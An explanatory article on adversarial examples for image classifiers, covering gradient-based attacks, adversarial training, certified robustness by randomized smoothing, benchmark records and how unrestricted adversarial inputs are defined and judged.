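# Image recognition and unrestricted adversarial inputs: how robust classifiers are, and how to judge when the problem is solved

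## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "bird" or "bicycle", with a confidence between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier give a label people would call wrong. In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker starts from a known photograph and may change it only very slightly. In a broader version of the problem, the attacker may submit any picture, as long as people have no doubt about what it shows. Such a picture is called an unrestricted adversarial input.

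### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers, and programmers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. From these numbers the classifier computes one score for every label it knows. The simplest design, a linear classifier, multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

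s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the input values, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps between them.

Another formula turns scores into confidences. With two labels it is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps a score of 0 to a confidence of 0.5, a score of 3 to about 0.95 and a score of −3 to about 0.05. With more labels, a generalisation called softmax turns the scores into confidences that sum to 1. The confidence is therefore only a rescaled score, and does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

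The weights come from training on labelled images. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy (2015) explains that the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score of the correct label. These effects together form the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises this score, and repeats with the next images.

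Developers then measure clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary images held back from training that the classifier labels correctly. Common test collections are MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). Clean accuracy is an average over images that nobody selected to cause errors.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

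Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two teams independently found a general method in 2013. Both treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used the gradient to solve it.

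Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted to a public archive in 2017), studied classifiers that separate malicious items from legitimate ones. Their attack starts with an item that the classifier catches, computes the direction in which the "malicious" score falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats until the score stops falling. If a step goes beyond a set distance from the original, the program moves the item back to the edge of the permitted region. The program continues past the classifier's boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer, because a sample that only just crosses is easy to stop by adjusting the threshold. On MNIST, the method made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7". On PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, a linear classifier almost always missed the malicious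 files after 5 to 10 additions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They report that they succeeded for every sample on all the networks they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, classified a range of altered photographs as "ostrich". People could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

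### Why many tiny changes add up

An attacker can reuse the code that computes gradients for training. During training, the gradient is used to adjust the weights while the image stays fixed. As Karpathy describes it, the attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how changing a pixel would affect the score of a chosen label. This computation takes negligible time for one image.

A linear classifier makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that it decides between "bird" and "bicycle", with a positive score meaning "bicycle". The image has n = 150,528 input values, the weights have an average size (ignoring sign) of m = 0.01, and the attacker may move each value by at most ε = 1/255, a single brightness step. For a linear classifier the gradient is simply the list of weights. The attacker therefore adds ε to every value whose weight is positive and subtracts ε from every value whose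 weight is negative. Each change raises the score, none cancels another, and the total is

ε × m × n = (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

The "bicycle" score for an image of a bird rises from −3 to 2.9, and the classifier's confidence that it shows a bicycle rises from 5% to about 95%, even though no brightness value changes by more than one step.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of n instead of with n. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than 5.9. With the same weights and ε, the worst-case shift for an MNIST digit would be only 0.03, because the digit has just 784 values.

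The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The weight size of 0.01 is illustrative, and a classifier with smaller weights has an output that is harder to change. When Karpathy trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a strong penalty on large weights made them more resistant but reduced their accuracy to 1.6%, compared with an already poor 3.0% for his best model.

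Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough near a given image for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the change η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that training minimizes, and it is large when the network assigns low confidence to the correct label y. The weights are θ and the image is x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input values is ∇ₓ J. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in this gradient, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. This requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

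The best-known example of the method uses a photograph of a panda. According to Papernotes' *Adversarial Examples*, a summary of the work, the network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, at an ε of 0.007. Larger tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar outcomes. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate was wrong 99% of the time after the attack. A more capable network on MNIST mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. In these MNIST tests ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, so the changes were plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice because people could still read the digits easily.

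Researchers still disagree about the cause. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, extremely improbable but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. On the linear account, they fill whole regions, which an attacker reaches by moving in roughly the right direction. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes a rival explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that datasets contain patterns that predict the label but do not match human perception, and that classifiers learn them. If they are right, a network may be vulnerable because it has learned its dataset well, and making it less linear would not remove the problem.

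### The attacker's goal and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", and is usually harder.

Attackers also differ in their access to the system. A white-box attacker has the model's code and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Intermediate cases, which NIST calls grey-box, include an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Black-box attackers can still search effectively for adversarial inputs. If the system returns confidences, the attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different images and comparing the answers. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between one label and another. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

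An attacker can also fool a model without querying it, because an adversarial image made against one model often fools another, an effect called transfer. The attacker builds or downloads a surrogate, which is a model whose weights are available. They then carry out a white-box attack on the surrogate and submit the resulting image to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST by splitting the training images into two halves. Adversarial images made against a network trained on the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network trained only on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

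In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) found that adversarial examples also transfer between quite different types of model, and used this to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Targeted attacks transfer less well. The 2020 survey cites a large-scale study by Liu and colleagues, in which untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted ones rarely kept their intended label on the new model.

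Some researchers regard the white-box setting as artificial. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that companies closely guard the weights of most deployed systems and can limit how many queries a user sends. This is a fair description of many commercial services, though limiting queries does not stop transfer attacks. Biggio and Roli recommend white-box testing because it shows how far performance can fall when the attacker knows everything. A classifier that withstands such an attacker does not depend on its weights staying secret.

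### Average-case and worst-case error

Clean accuracy reflects average-case error, the probability that a classifier mislabels an image drawn at random from some source. Attacks test for worst-case error, which occurs if any image in a permitted set gets a wrong label, however rare that image may be. A classifier can have a very low average-case error and still fail in the worst case on nearly every input, because random sampling almost never reaches the regions where the failures occur.

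Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and computed changes on images of digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, left the digits barely readable to people, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the digits easy to read but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In their experiments, classifiers that were more accurate on unaltered digits were not more resistant to computed changes. An average distortion of 0.065 was enough to make every answer wrong for a network with a test error of 1.54%, while a crude linear classifier with a test error of 20% required 0.14.

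Confident mistakes are the worst of these failures for someone who relies on a classifier, because a system that is unsure can decline to answer or ask a person. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) define a "confident mistake" as a wrong label that a classifier gives, despite being free to abstain, to an image that all human judges label the same way. They argue that designers should aim for systems that never make one, and they name two obstacles. Models at the time made confident mistakes even after subtle changes to an image, and a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another. For example, a defence against small pixel changes can fail on a slightly rotated photograph.

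It is also difficult to test whether a classifier makes no confident mistakes. One picture is enough to refute the claim, but a failed attack proves little, since the attack itself may be at fault. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that their neural networks for PDF files at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers, because the score was nearly flat in places and the attack could not use the gradient to guide its search. When they added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, it worked on the networks too. NIST describes the same pattern across the field: researchers publish defences tested against weak attackers, and others then break them with stronger attacks.

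A contest proposed in 2018 and a Metaculus forecasting question from 2019 both tried to set a checkable test of whether anyone can build an image classifier that makes no confident mistakes on any unambiguous picture.

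## Robustness within a perturbation budget

The usual robustness test counts how many photographs a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit, the perturbation budget. This is much narrower than testing whether the classifier makes no confident mistakes on any unambiguous picture.

### Norm balls and robust accuracy

Stating a budget exactly requires a measure of how far one image is from another. Researchers use a norm, which is a formula that turns a list of changes δ₁ to δₙ, one for each input value, into a single length. Two norms are common in this field:

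‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so changes in different parts of the image add up. All images within a distance ε of an image x form the norm ball around x:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of the image by up to eight brightness steps each, but not turn a single pixel from black to white, because that moves three values by 255 steps. The two changes have almost the same ℓ₂ length, 1.74 for eight steps everywhere and 1.73 for the single pixel (the square root of 3, for its three colour values).

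For a classifier f, robust accuracy is the share of test images x, with correct label y, that meet the condition

f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)

Nobody can check this condition by trying every picture, because the ball around one CIFAR-10 image can contain 17³⁰⁷² of them, with up to 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they have and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly, which is an upper bound on the true share. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, which is the share of images on which they show that no permitted attack can succeed.

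A perturbation budget also makes classifiers easier to test. If an attacker may submit any picture, someone has to decide what it shows before the classifier's answer can be marked. With a small budget, the tester can assume that the altered photograph still shows what the original showed, so a program can mark thousands of answers without human judges. This assumption only works for small budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half of the brightness range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey.

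"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" described robustness against a precisely defined class of attacks as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. Robustness within a perturbation budget is necessary for full resistance, because an attacker who can submit any picture can also submit a slightly altered photograph. A classifier that fails on recognisable images within the budget therefore also fails against an unrestricted attacker. But robustness within the budget is not sufficient, because real attackers don't have to stay within it.

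### Adversarial training

The most widely studied way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that a program attacks afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss on one image as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

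To solve the attacker's problem approximately, the program uses projected gradient descent (PGD). This method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For each training image, the program works as follows:

1. It picks a random starting point inside the ball.
2. It moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves any value that has left the ball back to the edge. This is the projection, Π.
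4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then trains the network on the resulting image with the correct label.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each within the budget of 8/255. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every weight update requires a new attack on the next images.

PGD may not come close to the true inner maximum, because the loss has many local maxima inside the ball and a gradient method stops at whichever one it reaches. The researchers tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. For the outer problem, they used Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient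 at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

In adversarial training, the strength of the attack and the size of the network both mattered. At large budgets, networks trained on one-step adversarial images learned to handle only the narrow set of images that this attack produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the ordinary task. Mądry and colleagues explain that larger networks help because a robust classifier has to separate whole balls around the images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary.

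On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network correctly labelled 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Its accuracy dropped sharply for changes only slightly larger than 0.3. CIFAR-10 was much harder. With ordinary training, a network labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly. With adversarial training, it managed 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The researchers called this "still far from satisfactory".

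### Standard attacks: AutoAttack and RobustBench

The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it.

The measured benefit of a defence can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. The module raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test. Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, beat plain adversarial training under PGD but did worse than it under AutoAttack.

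Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It combines four attacks, including modified versions of PGD, and needs no tuning. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if it labels the image correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models and lists the results next to their clean accuracy. Using the same attacks makes results comparable across research groups. A fixed set of attacks still cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence.

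### Certificates by randomized smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no image within a stated distance of the original changes the classifier's answer, so it does not depend on any particular attack. Exact proof methods analyze the network itself, and by 2019 they had scaled only to networks of moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a different method that works for networks of any size.

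Their method starts from an ordinary classifier f. To label an image x, the program makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every value of each copy, and runs all of them through f. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The answer is the label that f returns most often, and this voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

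R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so the votes cannot change much. With only two labels, the worst base classifier for the defender turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the copies that it mislabels on the side towards which the attacker is moving. For that classifier, the share of votes for the original label falls from pA to

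Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The original label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With two labels, pB equals 1 − pA, so the general formula gives the same radius. The theorem assumes nothing about f. It is also tight, since any longer change would fool some base classifier with the same vote shares.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. The radius is then

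R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

A change of length 0.3 could reduce the winning share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, far larger than the certificate covers, although it would not confuse a person. To certify the classifier against that change with the same noise, f would have to return the right label on 99.97% of the noisy copies.

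Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for its probability. If the limit was not above one half, the program abstained. The chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.1% for each image, and certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the program cannot certify much beyond four times σ. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, and accuracy falls:

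| ℓ₂ radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy of the same classifier on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These certified radii are small. If an attacker spreads a change of ℓ₂ length 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each value moves by about a third of one brightness step. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows changes of ℓ₂ length up to 6.1. Certified accuracies and leaderboard scores therefore describe very different sets of images. In 2024, *Certified PEFTSmoothing* still described randomized smoothing as the state-of-the-art certifiable method for the ℓ₂ norm.

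### Current records

The best measured results come from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the leading entry on each of the four tests, including one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Test | Robust models listed | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary classifier, clean accuracy |
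|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four leading entries use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies an already robust network after training. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had reported 73.71% on the main CIFAR-10 test earlier that year, and MeanSparse improved on this only slightly. The best CIFAR-10 figure rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 75% in 2024. The true increase is probably somewhat larger, because the 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack.

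In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the leaderboard's best figure but is not listed there. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares each image with typical examples of every class. Part of the comparison depends on the other images in the same batch, and small changes to the input can make the internal state jump. Wang acknowledges that this obstructs attacks that use gradients, and devised a separate test protocol to get around this. The result therefore depends on the strength of Wang's own attack, and should count as a claim until other researchers have tried to break the model. On ImageNet, Wang reports 60.6% on a sample of 5,000 images, which is below the leaderboard's best figure but not directly comparable with it.

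### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report their clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary classifier would achieve. Bunzel calculated the gap and found that robust models trailed the best ordinary classifier by an average of 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. Some of this gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers also use better network designs. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gaps shrank to 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points.

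The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an ordinary counterpart for each of the 30 robust models. Many of the CIFAR matches are approximate. The accuracies of the ordinary models also come from different publications with different training recipes, so a gap of a point or two may mean little.

Robust classifiers sacrifice less clean accuracy than they used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary classifier improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the robust system closest to the best ordinary classifier trails it by 4.3 points and combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

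Adversarial training has drawbacks beyond lower average accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined 326 ImageNet models on nine measures of quality. Adversarial training improved resistance to attacks and to changes of visual style, such as sketches in place of photographs, and made the models rely more on shape than on texture. It also lowered clean accuracy and made performance less even across classes. Confidence tended to become a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct, although an earlier study of one family of networks had found an improvement. A designer who wants a classifier to abstain when its confidence is low would need to check this before adopting a robust model.

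### Scaling laws and the limits of the test

A clean accuracy near 100% for ordinary models and a robust accuracy near 74% leave a wide gap on what is, by current standards, a toy dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close it. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, which they produced with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

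L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the fitted formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

By the formula, the previous record model, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the record model. With more computation and 500 million training images, the team's best network reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

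When the curves are extended, however, robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even if the generated images are perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training to match human performance on the attacked images. That is several hundred million times what their best network required, and would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain, and this one applies to one family of networks and one way of training them. The researchers conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and designs.

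The researchers also tested whether people would do better than their best network, which had mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled these 2,629 images. The human labellers did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the level where the scaling curves flatten. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

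This happens because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. The paper's headline figure of about 10% is the average human error, which includes images that some labellers recognised and others missed. Among the 727 invalid images, 39% were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object.

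The panel was small and not very independent, since it consisted of three labellers from the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so a change of eight brightness steps can destroy details that would survive in a larger photograph. The effect may also depend on the classifier. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that adversarial images made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against ordinary networks. If that holds generally, the share of invalid images in the test will grow as classifiers become more robust.

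A classifier that agreed with people on every image would still score below 100% on this test, so a perfect score is the wrong target. Removing the attacked images that no longer fit their labels raises the estimate for human accuracy to 96.46%. It raises the score of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at the time to 79.49%, which means the classifier got about one in five of the remaining images wrong.

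## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial input, and who decides its true label

An unrestricted adversarial input need not have an original photograph to supply its label, so its definition depends on human judgement.

### The definition

Let H(x) be the label that people give to an image x. It exists only if all human judges give x the same label and say that they are certain. For a blurred shape or a screen of static, H(x) does not exist. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer, which is either a label or an abstention. The unrestricted adversarial inputs for f are the members of the set

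U(f) = {x : H(x) exists, f(x) is a label, and f(x) ≠ H(x)}

A classifier makes no confident mistakes if this set is empty. The formula does not refer to an original image or a distance from one, so an untouched holiday photograph belongs to U(f) if the classifier mislabels it. A mislabelled picture that an attacker has given unnatural colours also belongs, provided that every judge still recognises the object.

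Perturbation budgets cover very few unrestricted inputs. Brown and colleagues estimated the share of all possible images of 229 by 229 pixels that lie within 16 brightness steps of any of 40,152 ImageNet test images. Their formula gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴, although the paper reports one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Both figures understate the share of recognizable images that the budget covers, because nearly all possible images are static that nobody could label.

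### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defences studied toy attackers with no counterpart in real security problems. They sorted attackers by what each may submit to the system:

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None that the researchers found convincing |
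| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that defeats a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer designs an advertisement from scratch as an image |
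| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the first two rows, the attacker starts from an image somebody else chose. In the piracy case, the attacker has no reason to hide the changes, because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with a crop or a wide border.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker because it makes the attack easier to deny and slower to discover. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can make a visible one or start from another image. This was one team's search, and they described their scenarios as sketches.

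The unrestricted adversarial inputs in U(f) are content-constrained. For instance, the attacker must submit a picture that is clearly of a bird, but it can be any bird and the picture need not look natural. Brown and colleagues call their attackers "unconstrained", but Gilmer and colleagues use that word more broadly, to include attackers like the phone thief, who may use an image that nobody would recognise as a face. A picture that nobody recognises is useless to an attacker in Brown and colleagues' contest.

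It also matters whether the attacker or the defender goes first. If attackers must settle on a method before the defender builds the classifier, the defender can collect examples of their images and train on them. If the defender goes first, attackers can tailor every image to the finished classifier. Gilmer and colleagues blame some of the field's repeated cycles of proposing and breaking defences on researchers not stating which case they meant. A claim that U(f) is empty only makes sense if the defender goes first, because it covers images that nobody has made yet.

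Some attacks on a system do not require a wrong label. Papers on defences often give the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it without knowing any machine learning. The camera image then contains no readable stop sign, so a classifier that finds none has made no mistake, and the image is not in U(f). The car may still drive through the junction, so its designers have to plan for missing signs however good the classifier is.

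### Two meanings of "unrestricted"

Many papers on attacks use "unrestricted" in a narrower sense, for a change that exceeds the usual norm budgets but still looks natural. Repainting a wall in the background is an example. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turned this usage into a formal definition. It starts from an original image that the classifier labels correctly. An altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets these conditions:

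- The label that people most often give it is the same as for the original.
- The classifier gives it a different label.
- People's average rating of how authentic it looks differs from their rating of real images by at most a tolerance Δ.

The two meanings cover different images. An image that an attacker makes from scratch can be in U(f), but Fazlija and colleagues exclude such images because there is no original to compare them with. A photograph that the classifier mislabelled from the start can also be in U(f) but does not meet their definition. But an altered image that six people in ten call a wolf and four call a husky could satisfy their condition on labels, although H(x) does not exist for it.

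Fazlija and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' contest paper as one source for the requirement that the picture look unmodified. The contest paper has no such requirement, and it lists simple guess-and-check among the ways to find an adversarial image.

The team's experiment, also called SCOOTER, tested whether published attacks meet the third condition. The researchers ran six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The target was a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

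| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DA | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

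Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2. Even the best attack missed it by a factor of more than five, although earlier papers had claimed that such images look unaltered. However, the participants had read an explanation of common image edits and practised on edited pictures, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. The attacks may also have needed coarser changes to fool the robust target than to fool an ordinary network.

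The researchers also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a cheaper judge. It flagged between 89% and 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP.

Whether a picture looks unaltered is a separate question from whether its label is clear. In one of the study's examples, NCF turned a green lizard an unrealistic red, so the picture is obviously edited, but people can still see that it shows a lizard. A photograph of a distant shape at dusk may look genuine even though nobody can name the shape. SCOOTER's participants rated authenticity and did not say what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from their ratings how many of the images belong to U(f).

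For the same reason, the poor ratings are little comfort to a defender who must withstand any unambiguous picture. NCF fooled an adversarially trained network on 92% of the photographs, and each result that judges still recognise with certainty counts as a confident mistake. It is less clear that ACA's images count, because the attack often makes the main object abstract. An attacker who has to get past a guard needs images that look unaltered, but one who only wants to get a forbidden picture through an automatic filter just needs its true label to be obvious.

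### Distribution shift and fooling images

Classifiers also make mistakes when the images they receive in use differ from their training images, for example because of fog, a new camera or a change from photographs to sketches. This is ordinary distribution shift, and nobody selects the images to cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues consider an image adversarial if an attacker supplied it, which may not be clear from the image alone. For example, a pedestrian might wear a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it by coincidence or as an attack.

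The difference is whether the images are chosen using the defender's classifier. A procedure that ignores the classifier produces images from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on, whereas an attacker who consults the classifier before choosing each image does not produce a fixed distribution. Training on foggy photographs can greatly lower a classifier's average error in fog, but U(f) may still contain foggy photographs for an attacker to find.

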